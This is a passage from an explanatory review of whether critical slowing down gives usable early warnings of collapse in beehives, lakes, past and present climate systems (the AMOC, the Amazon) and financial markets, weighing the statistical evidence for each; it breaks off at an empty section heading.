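*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* follows one case, honeybee colony collapse, from theory to prediction. Colonies carrying the mite *Varroa destructor* and the deformed wing virus can collapse within one or two years, and a warning might give beekeepers time to act.

The researchers began with individual bees. A published diagram of the influences on a bee's health contains reinforcing feedbacks, so a bee could in principle have two stable states and tip between them. But nobody can yet measure a bee's health reliably without killing it, so this would be no use for monitoring. The researchers therefore turned to the colony, using a model with H bees working in the hive and F foragers:

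dH/dt = L(H + F)/(w + H + F) − R

dF/dt = R − mF, where R = H(α − σF/(H + F)).

Here L is the rate at which the queen lays eggs, and w determines how large the colony must be to raise most of them. R is the rate at which hive bees become foragers, which falls when foragers are plentiful. The control parameter is m, the foragers' death rate. As m rises, the colony shrinks until it reaches zero at a transcritical bifurcation, at about m = 0.355 per day with the study's parameter values. Two more detailed models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same kind of bifurcation.

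Recovery should therefore slow before a colony collapses. The model also implies that a colony gets steadily smaller as it approaches this bifurcation, so its average size is itself a warning. A lake near a fold, by contrast, may look almost unchanged.

The researchers then simulated the first model with white noise at ten fixed death rates between 0.25 and 0.35, and used Kendall's τ to test whether variance and autocorrelation rose from one death rate to the next. The trends became significant once each simulation lasted about 1,600 days, provided that samples were less than 100 days apart. When each simulation lasted only one year, significant results appeared intermittently, however often the researchers sampled. The ten 1,600-day runs therefore required about 44 years of data in total, even without seasonal variation.

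A year is too short because the system recovers slowly. The study gives a recovery rate of 0.078 per day at the lowest death rate and 0.056 at the highest, so one year covers fewer than 30 return times. The standard error of an estimated recovery rate is therefore at least 27 per cent, about as large as the whole fall from 0.078 to 0.056. The printed equations and parameter values seem to imply even slower recovery, about 0.013 per day at the lowest death rate, in which case a year covers only about five return times.

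The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five were in an apiary that the researchers left untreated, where mites infested the colonies naturally. The researchers treated the other five, which were 4 kilometres away in the same weather, against mites. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the five infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

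Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts. They also rose in healthy ones. The AUCs, for which 0.5 is chance, were:

| Indicator | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum | – | 0.48 |
| Spectral slope | – | 0.50 |

A fall in mean temperature did better than any measure of slowing, which is consistent with the model. The researchers caution that the sample is too small for firm conclusions, and a simple calculation supports them. With five hives in each group and one value per hive, the AUC of a useless indicator varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Every figure in the table is within one standard deviation of 0.5. None of these indicators separated the hives well, and the data do not show that mean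 temperature is a better indicator than variance.

The researchers also used the trend in mean temperature to raise alarms, choosing the threshold that worked best on these same hives. With the 20-minute data, the rule eventually flagged all ten hives, including the six that survived. With daily averages, it again flagged all six survivors but missed two of the four colonies that collapsed, including the one whose temperature dropped earliest. The researchers reasonably suggest that an imperfect alert a month ahead could still help a beekeeper, but a rule that flags every hive doesn't help a beekeeper decide which ones to treat. The researchers could not calculate exact lead times because they did not know the dates the colonies died.

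Temperature was also a poor substitute for the number of bees. In four hives it stayed steady between August and October while the colony shrank, and in three it fell later in the autumn while the colony held steady or grew. Bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, much as the controller in the drone aircraft kept the flight path normal by working harder. The effort bees put into heating might therefore reveal more than the hive's temperature, but nobody measured that effort here.

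### Why the indicators did poorly

The indicators may have failed because there was no bifurcation to detect. This is a good explanation for many of the misses that Burthe and colleagues counted, since their turning points included ordinary changes of trend. It may also explain failures in some of the lakes that Gsell and colleagues chose, because they could not prove that the documented shifts were critical transitions. But O'Brien and colleagues removed the doubtful cases as well as they could, and the indicators still performed poorly on the rest. Either their criteria let through shifts that were not critical transitions, or the poor performance also had another cause.

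A likely explanation for the indicators' poor performance is that the wrong variables were observed. Every kind of plankton was labelled by what happened to the whole group, so many of the 44 "transitioning" records may have captured little of the variation along the critical direction. Combining records should have reduced this problem, but it helped only slightly. Gsell and colleagues used knowledge of the mechanism to choose their variables carefully, yet indicators for different variables in the same lake still gave conflicting results. Success did not depend on whether the variable described a species, a group or the whole ecosystem.

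The evidence that records were too short is strongest for the bees, because the simulations had a known bifurcation, the right variable and well-behaved noise, and a year of data was still not enough. The lake records are probably too short as well. The ones O'Brien and colleagues analysed had a median length of 17 years once they had removed the data that followed each transition. With yearly data, a window half that long contains about eight values, and the standard error of an autocorrelation near 0.5 is about 0.3. Monthly data have a different problem, since algae reproduce within days and a monthly average covers several generations. Gsell and colleagues found often low and sometimes negative autocorrelations, which they attribute to sampling too rarely. They found no relation between an indicator's success and the record's length or sampling interval, but 16 records are too few to rule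 one out.

None of these studies directly tested whether conditions changed too fast, because that requires a record of the control parameter. Rapid change is plausible for the bees, since mites, bad weather or a food shortage can raise mortality within weeks. It may also explain why all four indicators failed at Lake Veluwe before the water cleared in the 1990s. Commercial fishing may have reduced the bream too quickly for the lake to show any slowing. O'Brien and colleagues note that nutrients can arrive in pulses or steps, whereas the theory assumes a slow, steady change.

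For the hives, short records and a poor variable are enough to explain the failure without any fault in the theory. The lake data can't distinguish between the explanations. This uncertainty matters less to a manager than to a theorist, because a manager with a 20-year record and no experiment usually can't tell in advance which condition the lake violates.

### Ranking resilience instead of predicting collapse

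Defenders of the indicators have largely stopped claiming that the indicators predict collapses. After Gsell and colleagues published their results, Scheffer agreed that nobody could predict a shift, since chance plays a part (Resource, the magazine of Wageningen University, 2017). He said researchers could still measure whether a system was losing or gaining vitality, and that his group now spoke of "indicators of resilience" instead of early warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes similarly recommend reading the indicators as probabilistic evidence that resilience is changing.

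On this view, an agency responsible for 50 similar lakes could use the indicators to decide which ones to inspect or protect first, even if it couldn't predict when any would collapse. Gsell and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with continuous, automated monitoring of several lakes with similar properties. Comparing lakes would also avoid some of the problems of a single record, because weather that affects every lake in a region would not change their ranking much.

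However, the ranking is only as reliable as the lakes are similar. Wind and other disturbances differ between lakes, and could change the order even if every lake recovered equally fast. "Resilience" also has two meanings, which Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace to the ecologist C. S. Holling. The indicators estimate engineering resilience, which is how fast a lake recovers from a small disturbance. A manager deciding which lake to protect mostly wants to know its ecological resilience, which is how large a disturbance it can absorb.

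The claim can be tested even if it doesn't predict dates, because AUCs measure how well an indicator ranks systems. The indicators failed to rank the beehives, which were about as similar as real colonies can be, with the same weather and the same sensors. But that test used a poor proxy and only ten colonies, and it ranked the hives by how consistently each indicator rose over a few months, not by its level. The results from the laboratory cyanobacteria and the damaged drones are more encouraging. When the experimenters measured the right variable, slower recovery or higher autocorrelation tended to identify the more fragile system.

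O'Brien and colleagues would stop basing ecological prediction on critical transitions. They favour methods that use records of several species to estimate how strongly each affects the others, then calculate the community's stability from those estimates. One such method identified vulnerable periods in fish communities. These methods don't assume that a bifurcation is near, so a loss of stability is informative even in a lake that can't tip. However, they need good records of many species.

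Researchers could directly test how well the indicators rank ecosystems by ordering many similar ones by their indicators and then seeing which changed most after the same drought or heatwave. Few ground-based monitoring programmes cover enough sites for this, but satellite vegetation records, including those for the Amazon, cover thousands of places.

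## Climate records: past shifts, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon

Climate scientists cannot compare the Atlantic circulation or the Amazon rainforest with many similar systems, as they can with lakes, and neither has collapsed since measurements began. They have therefore tested the indicators on abrupt changes in the distant past and looked for the same signs in modern records. Some have also tried to predict a date of collapse by extrapolating those signs.

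### Eight ancient shifts

In *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues studied the eight past shifts that the 2009 review in *Nature* later cited. The oldest is the end of "greenhouse Earth" about 34 million years ago, when ice caps formed on a planet that had been tropical for hundreds of millions of years. Four are the ends of ice ages, two are abrupt changes as the world emerged from the last ice age, and the most recent is North Africa's change from savanna to desert about 5,000 years ago.

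Nobody measured these climates directly, so the records are proxies, measurable traces that vary with the climate. They include calcium carbonate in Pacific sediment, isotopes in Antarctic ice and wind-blown African dust on the sea floor. Dakos and colleagues kept only the part of each record before the shift, removed the slow trend and measured lag-1 autocorrelation in sliding windows.

Autocorrelation rose in all eight records. Kendall's τ was 0.83 before the end of greenhouse Earth, 0.80 before the end of the last ice age and 0.69 before the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that interrupted the warming that followed the ice age. In the other five records it ranged from 0.17 to 0.59. Comparisons with surrogate series suggested that chance was unlikely to explain the three strongest trends, but could well explain about half of the eight. The three strongest trends came from the most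 detailed records, which had more than 450 points each. The African record had only about 30 points before the shift, spaced almost a century apart.

Dakos and colleagues combined the eight p-values using Fisher's method and found a probability of 0.003 that chance alone would produce the whole set. This is good evidence that some of the trends were real, but not that all of them were. For example, three p-values of 0.01 and five of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, even though a p-value of 0.5 is no evidence of a trend.

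The same analysis gave a τ between 0.87 and 0.91 in three climate models that the researchers pushed slowly through a fold, so such slowing can be visible in climate data. But all eight real records ended in a shift, so measuring the false-alarm rate would require testing the long stretches of climate archives without a shift.

### Ice-age warmings without a signal

During the last ice age, Greenland's climate repeatedly jumped from very cold to milder, in changes called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, looked for rising variance and autocorrelation before each jump in a detailed ice core. None of the events showed a significant rise in both indicators. The paper gives the number of events as 17 in the text and 25 in a caption.

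They concluded that the jumps were caused by noise, so nobody could have predicted them much in advance. The intervals between events support this, because they roughly follow an exponential distribution, as one would expect if the chance of a jump were the same every year, regardless of how long the cold had already lasted.

A real trend could be hard to see before any single event, which weakens the evidence from the missing signals. In Ditlevsen and Johnsen's simulation of an approaching fold, the autocorrelation estimates were so uncertain that variance gave the clearer warning. Averaging over 17 events would reduce the random error by a factor of about four. Cimatoribus and colleagues (2012), in *DO events*, used average statistical properties of the fluctuations and found that an approaching bifurcation fit the data better than noise-induced jumps. The cause of the events therefore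 remains disputed. Even if Cimatoribus and colleagues are right, an average over past events could help identify the mechanism without making the next event predictable.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen also criticised the claims about the eight older shifts for relying on autocorrelation alone, because they accept only a rise in both autocorrelation and variance as a sign of an approaching fold.

Wagner and Eisenman (2015) simulated the loss of summer sea ice in a simple climate model that had no bifurcation. As the climate warmed, the autocorrelation of the ice area still rose, while its variance fell. Autocorrelation alone would therefore have wrongly suggested an approaching tipping point. An increase in heat capacity could produce this combination. If the part of the climate that responds to disturbances needs twice as much heat to warm by one degree, but loses heat at the same rate per degree,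 its recovery rate halves, and so does its variance under the same random heating.

### The Atlantic circulation and its stand-in

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries heat and salt northwards near the surface. In the far north, the water becomes dense enough to sink, then flows back south at depth. Salt makes water denser, which creates a reinforcing feedback. When the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north, so less water sinks and the circulation weakens further.

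It is uncertain whether this feedback is strong enough to give the AMOC two stable states. *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues, 2024) reports that theory, traces of past climates and some climate models support a second, weak state, but other models have only one stable state. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has medium confidence, based mostly on climate models, that the AMOC will not collapse before 2100. In the few simulations where warming causes a collapse, estimates of the warming required range from 1.4 to 8 °C.

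Direct measurements of the AMOC's strength began only in 2004, too recently for an analysis of critical slowing down over many decades. Researchers therefore use "fingerprints", longer records that vary with the circulation. The most common is the average sea-surface temperature in the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents south of Greenland, minus the average for all oceans. This part of the Atlantic has cooled while almost everywhere else has warmed, which a weaker AMOC carrying less heat north would explain.

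In *Observation-based early-warning signals for a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, the climate scientist Niklas Boers (2021) reported significant slowing in this index and in other fingerprints based on temperature and salinity. He estimated the recovery rate by relating each change in a record to the value before it, while allowing the persistence of random disturbances to vary over time. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that longer-lasting weather would be mistaken for a loss of stability.

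The finding suggests that North Atlantic temperatures now return to normal more slowly than they used to, but it doesn't show how much stability remains. In *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point* (2008), Scheffer similarly said of the ancient shifts that slowing shows a system is heading for a critical point, but that in practice it is difficult to say how close that point is.

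### From slowing to a date

Researchers have tried to overcome this limit by extrapolating. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes an "excellent prediction" of the end of greenhouse Earth from the sediment that formed before it. But the date of that shift was already known, and the test used one of the records with the strongest trends.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen made a real forecast in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023). They assumed that their version of the temperature index, x, follows the normal form of a fold with white noise:

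dx/dt = μ − A(x − m)² + ση(t).

Here A and m are constants, and μ is the distance to the threshold. They assumed that μ stayed constant until year t₀ and then fell linearly to zero. The recovery rate is k = 2√(Aμ), so k² also falls linearly and reaches zero at the fold. They estimated the date at which μ reaches zero by maximum likelihood, which finds the values of the unknown constants that make the observed record most probable.

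Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated that a collapse would occur around the middle of this century, within an interval that ScienceBlog gives as 2025 to 2095. They calculated the interval by simulating their fitted model many times, so it accounts for random error if the model is right, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

A made-up example shows how sensitive such a date is to errors in the recovery rate. Suppose the rate was 3 per year in 1950 and 2 per year in 2000. Its square fell from 9 to 4 in 50 years, and at that pace it will reach zero in 2040. But a rate of 2 per year estimated from a 50-year window has a standard error of at least 14 per cent. If the true rate in 2000 was higher by that much, the date moves to 2068, or to 2024 if it was lower. This calculation assumes that the model is exactly right and that the 1950 value has no error.

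### Why the dates range over thousands of years

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that nobody can reliably date a collapse in this way. One of these colleagues is Boers, who reported the slowing. They object to the assumptions behind the forecast, the index and the temperature data.

All folds share the same normal form only near the threshold, and nobody knows whether the AMOC is near its threshold. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the method of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen to a simple AMOC model that also has a fold but follows a different equation away from it, and the estimated tipping dates were too early. The method's fit to the real index also implies that the effect of a disturbance on the AMOC fades within about four months, whereas in climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over periods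 of 5 to 100 years. A natural swing lasting several decades can therefore resemble a trend towards collapse. Ben-Yami and colleagues also cite a test on a complex climate model in which the AMOC does tip. Most 150-year stretches of data from that model did not give an accurate date.

The method also assumes that there is a tipping point. The team generated 10,000 records from a linear system that cannot tip, with a drifting average and disturbances that grew more persistent. The maximum-likelihood method gave a tipping date for every record, and a simpler extrapolation from autocorrelation gave one for about three-quarters of them. Boers's way of estimating the recovery rate gave a date for about half, because an unchanging rate will appear to move towards zero half the time. A significance test on the trend would have rejected most of those dates, which is a good reason to test for slowing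 before extrapolating it.

Any predicted date also depends on future conditions. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration has risen roughly in a straight line since 1850, but it would continue that way only in an extreme scenario with a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy and no climate policy. Other factors also affect the AMOC. Aerosol pollution probably limited its weakening in recent decades, and meltwater from Greenland does not increase in proportion to global temperature. If emissions fell, the AMOC might never reach the threshold, even if the estimate of its past stability were perfect.

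The index is an imperfect substitute for the AMOC. Changes in the atmosphere also affect temperatures in the subpolar gyre, and the correlation between the index and the circulation varies over time. In some of the climate models that best represent the layering of the gyre's water, the gyre can tip by itself. Critical slowing down in the index might therefore be a warning about the gyre even if the AMOC as a whole is stable.

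Finally, changes in the temperature records affect the indicators. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century and left large parts of the ocean unsampled. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used HadISST1, a dataset that fills gaps with values close to the average when there is little information. Those values damp the early fluctuations, so the later rise in variance is partly due to better measurements. A dataset that leaves the gaps empty has the opposite problem, because its later averages include more measurements and so vary less. Ben-Yami and colleagues compared four datasets and found that variance increased over the whole period only in HadISST1. They conclude that nobody can determine the true trend in North Atlantic variance before the 1970s.

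These choices can change the date by thousands of years. With the same index and method, the HadISST1 dataset gives a collapse this century, while ERSSTv5 gives one after the year 3000. With a different fingerprint, ERSSTv5 gives a date beyond 4700. The team also used 200 versions of a third dataset, each a plausible reconstruction of past temperatures. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), 47 of the 200 gave no finite collapse date with one fingerprint. ScienceBlog puts the full range of dates at 2050 to 8065.

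Much of this criticism does not apply to the finding of slowing itself. Ben-Yami and colleagues report that an earlier analysis still found a significant trend in the recovery rate after allowing for errors in the temperature data. The size of the trend varied by 40 per cent in one dataset and 14 per cent in another, but its direction did not change. Allowing for the same errors gave tipping dates ranging from 2050 to never. A trend can be useful even if only its direction is reliable, but a tipping date has to be fairly precise.

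### Twenty-seven models without slowing

Climate models are another way to check the index. If something other than a weakening AMOC can make the index slow down, the index might also slow down in simulations where the AMOC is stable. Boers and colleagues published such a test in *PLOS Climate* on 7 October 2026, which is the final version of the 2024 study by Ben-Yami, Blaschke and colleagues. They examined simulations of 1850 to 2014 from 27 models in CMIP6, an international project in which climate centres run their models under the same conditions.

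Many of the models had several runs, which differ only in their natural variability. There were 133 runs in total, according to a conference poster on the study. For each run, the researchers calculated the temperature index and the AMOC's strength at two latitudes, which gave 399 records. They tested variance, autocorrelation and Boers's recovery rate as indicators. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about seven of the 133 runs should show a rise in any one indicator of the index by chance.

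No model showed the slowing in the temperature index that appears in observations. The 2024 preprint reports slightly fewer significant rises in the index than chance would produce. Of the 399 records of AMOC strength, 36 had a recovery rate that moved significantly towards zero, compared with about 20 expected by chance, and a few models accounted for many of the 36. But only four runs showed this change at both latitudes. Boers and colleagues conclude that the simulated AMOC was not losing stability over this period, though individual runs can look as if it were.

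They argue that the slowing in the observed index is likely to come from the AMOC, which could be losing stability in reality but not in the models. The simulations include changes in the atmosphere, pollution and greenhouse gases, and none of these made the index slow down when the AMOC was stable. The argument assumes, as the poster states, that at least some of the models represent well any other process that could slow the index.

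That assumption is hard to check, and the models don't match the historical record. In many of the simulations, the AMOC strengthened between 1850 and 1985, whereas the observed index has declined. The simulated strengthening may be partly due to the models responding too strongly to aerosols. Climate scientists also suspect that such models make the AMOC too stable. This would explain why the models fail to reproduce a real loss of stability, but a model that fails to reproduce one process in the North Atlantic could also fail to reproduce others that affect the index.

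The comparison also does not account for changes in ships, instruments or gap-filling, which could produce a trend in the real index. The simulations are unaffected by these changes because they have a temperature for every place and month. The earlier work on data errors reduces this concern but does not eliminate it. Researchers could test it more directly by deleting simulated temperatures wherever nobody took real ones, filling the gaps as the real datasets do and repeating the analysis.

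The study suggests that the index has a low false-alarm rate, at least in simulated oceans. It doesn't show how often the index slows down when a collapse is approaching, so we can't calculate how much the observed slowing should raise the estimated probability of a collapse. Few models have an AMOC that collapses under warming, and the preprint notes that no study had tested the index on them. The preprint was accordingly more cautious than the published paper, concluding that the index was not prone to false positives but that the results could neither confirm nor rule out its value for detecting an approaching collapse.

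*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) challenges the common view that the AMOC has already weakened. A system can lose stability while its average state hardly changes, so that result would not by itself rule out critical slowing down. But it would make it harder to treat the temperature index as a record of the AMOC.

### The Amazon from space

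The Amazon rainforest returns much of its rain to the air, and some of that water falls again further inland. Losing trees can therefore dry out the remaining forest, creating a reinforcing feedback. Satellites cover the whole forest, so researchers can compare thousands of locations, which they can't do for the AMOC.

Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022), in *Pronounced loss of Amazon rainforest resilience since the early 2000s*, measured the autocorrelation of vegetation in each grid cell, mainly using vegetation optical depth. This is a measure of how much plants weaken the natural microwave radiation from the ground, which depends on how much water they hold. They found that more than three-quarters of the forest had been losing resilience since the early 2000s, with faster loss in drier areas and closer to human activity.

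This pattern is more persuasive than a rise in the overall average, because one would expect drier or more disturbed forest to lose stability. However, the thousands of grid cells are not independent tests, because neighbouring cells have the same droughts and the data for every cell come from the same satellites.

No single satellite has operated long enough, so the record merges data from several. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that autocorrelation can rise artificially when a new satellite has less measurement error than the one before. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that the bias is especially strong in records averaged over many places. This is plausible because averaging reduces local errors but doesn't remove the effect of a satellite change on every cell. Variance is a partial check, because a better instrument lowers it, while slower recovery under steady weather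 raises it. The pattern across the forest is another check, because a change of satellite alone is unlikely to affect areas near roads and farms more than others.

Clouds hide the forest from satellites that measure visible and infrared light, and filling the missing months smooths the record. Microwaves pass through cloud more easily, but even a single bad reading can distort both indicators. In a window of 60 monthly values with a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, replacing one value with an error of six standard deviations raises the variance to about 1.6 and lowers the autocorrelation to about 0.3. When the bad month drops out of the window, autocorrelation jumps back to 0.5, which looks like a sudden loss of stability. A real drought that lasts many months tends to raise both indicators while it is in the window, whether or not the forest recovers more slowly afterwards.

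It is also unclear which measurement best represents the forest's stability. A satellite might record greenness or water content, while the feared change is a loss of trees. There is also no one obvious control parameter, since deforestation and the length of the dry season matter as well as total rainfall. The results are reasonable evidence that much of the forest now responds more slowly to disturbances, but they do not identify a threshold or the time left before it.

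### What the present records support

In *Destabilization of Earth system tipping elements*, published in *Nature Geoscience* in October 2025, Boers and colleagues reviewed evidence on the AMOC, the Amazon rainforest, the Greenland ice sheet and the South American monsoon. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's summary, they conclude that observations suggest all four systems have lost stability in recent decades, and that unmitigated warming could push them past critical thresholds. The indicators support the first conclusion much more directly than the second, because estimating where a threshold lies requires evidence from physical models and past climates.

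The four systems also affect one another, which makes a warning from any one of them harder to interpret. According to the summary, slowing in one system can spread to another that is not approaching a threshold. For example, rainfall over the Amazon might vary more slowly because the Atlantic does. Interactions can also hide real slowing.

In 2021 Boers and Rypdal reported critical slowing down in the central-western part of the Greenland ice sheet, using heights that they reconstructed from melt in three ice cores. They also fitted a simple model whose threshold could suggest that this part of the ice sheet had already passed the point of no return. Ben-Yami and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the model is so simple and nobody knows how well three cores represent the whole ice sheet.

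*Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether current knowledge is enough to anticipate any large, irreversible change of this kind. Studies of early warnings usually assume a fold bifurcation, but it is unclear whether the AMOC collapses seen in simulations are true transitions between two stable states or long, temporary responses to a disturbance.

A steady recovery rate would not be very reassuring either. In 2008 Dakos and colleagues pointed out that carbon dioxide is rising quickly compared with how fast ice caps and ocean heat respond, so these systems may not show detectable slowing within a century even if they are approaching a threshold. Slowing might be easier to detect in faster parts of the climate, such as regional patterns of atmospheric circulation.

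## Financial records: crashes, volatility and interbank networks

A stock-market crash resembles a tipping point because prices drop within days, the drop forces some investors to sell, and recovery can take years. But bad news or a run of random selling could also tip a stable market without a bifurcation or any slowing beforehand. Daily price records go back more than a century, so researchers have been able to look for slowing before the most famous crashes.

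### A century of the Dow Jones

Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, studied five stock indices: the Dow Jones before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008; the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the last three; and the German DAX and British FTSE before the last two. They used the 1,000 trading days (about four years) before each index's peak in the crash year, to exclude the crash itself. They then followed the usual procedure with 500-day windows and measured the trends over the final 250 days.

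Autocorrelation showed little or no trend before any of the crashes, and any trends were no stronger than those in surrogate series. Variance rose strongly before all four Dow crashes, but the statistical support was weaker for the other American indices. The fluctuations grew at high and low frequencies alike, so the spectrum did not redden.

This pattern fits growing noise better than critical slowing down, so Guttal and colleagues argue that stronger disturbances tipped the markets while they were still far from a fold bifurcation. They could not tell whether the disturbances came from outside the market or from traders reacting to one another.

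Guttal and colleagues also searched 115 years of Dow data for episodes in which τ exceeded 0.9 for both variance and low-frequency power. They found 16, linked nine to crises and counted the other seven as false alarms. Some of these links are loose. One episode ended in May 1927, more than two years before the 1929 crash, and another began more than four years before the crash of 2000. If a crisis has to start within a year of the episode's first day, only seven of the 16 warnings were correct. They say that the indicators missed no important crisis, but their table lists only crises near an episode, so it can't confirm this.

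The signal still seems to contain some information. The episodes cover about 22 of the 115 years, so a random date would have about a one-in-five chance of falling within one. Three of the four major crashes fell within an episode, and the 1929 crash came ten days after one ended. This is unlikely to be luck, but an alarm that lasts for years is little help to an investor.

### Why prices hide autocorrelation

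Variance can rise even when the market's recovery from disturbances isn't slowing, because large price changes tend to follow other large ones, a pattern called volatility clustering. The disturbances get stronger because news arrives in bursts and because investors who lose borrowed money may have to sell, which moves prices again.

Traders keep the autocorrelation of returns (percentage changes in price) low. If daily returns had an autocorrelation of 0.3, a 2 per cent drop would imply a drop of about 0.6 per cent the next day. Traders who noticed this would sell immediately, so most of the second drop would happen at once. *Emerging interdependence between stock values during financial crashes* cites studies that found strong correlations in returns over periods of up to hours, but little correlation usually remains from one day to the next.

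The logarithm of the price, by contrast, is the running total of nearly unpredictable returns, so it is close to a random walk, which has no equilibrium to return to. Its recovery rate is zero in calm years as well as before a crash, so it always resembles a system at a bifurcation.

Subtracting a smooth trend makes the price appear to recover at a speed that depends on the smoothing. For a pure random walk, the residuals have an autocorrelation of about 0.80 when the smoothing uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days, and about 0.92 when the standard deviation is 25 days. Both figures result from the smoothing and don't measure the market's stability.

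### Four crises and shorter windows

In *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018) used the 10-day smoothing on six series from four crises. They analysed stock indices, the TED spread (a measure of perceived credit risk) and the VIX (a measure of the volatility investors expect). Their records covered 200 or 500 trading days before each crisis, with windows half as long. They made 1,000 surrogate price records by resampling the daily returns and adding them up.

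The table gives the trend in autocorrelation, with the share of surrogates that had at least as high a trend in brackets.

| Crisis and series | 200-day record | 500-day record |
|---|---|---|
| Black Monday 1987, S&P 500 | 0.78 (0.045) | −0.57 (0.84) |
| Asian crisis 1997, Hang Seng | −0.29 (0.67) | 0.39 (0.25) |
| Dot-com crash 2000, NASDAQ | −0.67 (0.90) | −0.56 (0.83) |
| 2008 crisis, S&P 500 | −0.64 (0.87) | −0.56 (0.83) |
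| 2008 crisis, TED spread | 0.49 (0.19) | −0.38 (0.70) |
| 2008 crisis, VIX | −0.60 (0.87) | −0.51 (0.83) |

Only the rise before Black Monday was significant at the 5 per cent level, and it became a fall when the longer record was used. Twelve independent tests would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one such result by luck, so this is very weak evidence of slowing.

The standard deviation did not rise significantly before any of the crises, though the rise was close to significant before the 2000 and 2008 crises. Diks and colleagues say this does not contradict the rising variance found in the earlier study, because the crises, windows and tests differed. They considered 500-day windows too long to detect trends that might develop within months.

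Some researchers do report slowing. *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) reports both slowing and flickering in a bubble linked to the global financial crisis. *Are Critical Slowing Down Indicators Useful to Detect Financial Crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti) covers ten European exchanges and the United States around the same crisis and reports mixed results that depended partly on the series. According to Diks and colleagues, Tan and Cheong observed slowing in the American housing market. House prices may be a better variable to watch because people can't trade houses quickly enough to remove every predictable pattern.

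Researchers disagree even about whether fluctuations grow before a crash. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) describes the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 as following accelerating growth, often with stable or falling volatility. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure fluctuations. Guttal and colleagues found that the variance of detrended prices rose before the 2000 crash in the Dow and the S&P 500, but the volatility of returns showed no consistent strong rise.

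### Swap rates before Lehman

Other researchers study how parts of the financial system depend on one another. Quax, Kandhai and Sloot found a signal in interest rates that could have warned of the investment bank Lehman Brothers' September 2008 collapse three to six months in advance, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Information transmission a good predictor of credit crisis*.

The study used about twelve years of daily prices for interest-rate swaps in dollars and euros. In a swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a rate that varies with the market. The contracts last one to thirty years, and banks use them to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. If a bank has trouble meeting its short-term contracts, its long-term ones also lose value, and its partners have to buy replacements. So if banks become more dependent on one another, the prices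 of short and long swaps could also become more dependent on each other.

Quax and his colleagues measured this dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information declines toward a baseline as the difference in contract length grows. The "information dissipation length" is the increase in that difference over which the amount above the baseline halves. A longer dissipation length means changes in one part of the market affect more distant parts.

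They computed this length from the latest 300 daily returns and counted a warning when it rose more than two standard deviations above its average over 750 trading days. In the dollar market, the first clear warning came 118 trading days before the bankruptcy but lasted only eight days, and the next lasted seven. In the euro market, a warning began 67 trading days before the bankruptcy and lasted 117. The dollar signal had been rising since early 2004, which probably raised the average used for comparison and made the later warnings brief.

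This signal measures how far dependence extends across contracts, not how quickly the market recovers, so it is closer to the correlation length in a magnet than to critical slowing down. Autocorrelation in the same data gave no sustained early warning except in one euro series, and that warning disappeared with longer windows.

The threshold was set to give a cluster of warnings about once every three years. Crises as severe as the one in 2008 are much rarer, so most warnings would come before a milder crisis or none. A single bankruptcy is also too little evidence to estimate how often the signal would miss one.

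### Lending between Dutch banks

Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, studied the links between banks directly, using 44 quarterly maps of lending among 91 to 102 Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. Each map showed a link wherever one bank had an exposure of more than 1.5 million euros to another.

The number of banks and links barely changed as the crisis approached, so the researchers compared patterns of lending with those in random networks. The first random networks matched the real one only in the number of banks and links. Compared with these, pairs of banks that lent to each other were unusually common until 2008, when their number dropped abruptly, but by then the crisis had already arrived.

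In the second comparison, the random networks also preserved each bank's number of lenders and borrowers. Lending patterns now stayed close to those expected from the random networks until the first quarter of 2005, three years before 2008, when they began to move steadily away.

The researchers also found an earlier anomaly. From the third quarter of 2000 to the end of 2004, there were unusually many loops in which bank A lent to B, B to C, and C to A, with no lending in the other direction. Each bank in such a loop may underestimate its risk, because it doesn't know that its own loan indirectly supports the bank that lends to it.

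These are changes in the network's structure, and the study did not measure whether anything recovered more slowly. The patterns might help a regulator find hidden risks, but the evidence that they predict crises is thin. It comes from one country and one crisis, and the study treats loops as a warning both when they were unusually common and when they later became unusually rare. A regulator would also need complete data on who lends to whom, because Squartini and colleagues show that the signals would not have been visible in a network reconstructed from each bank's number of links.

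### Tests on later crises

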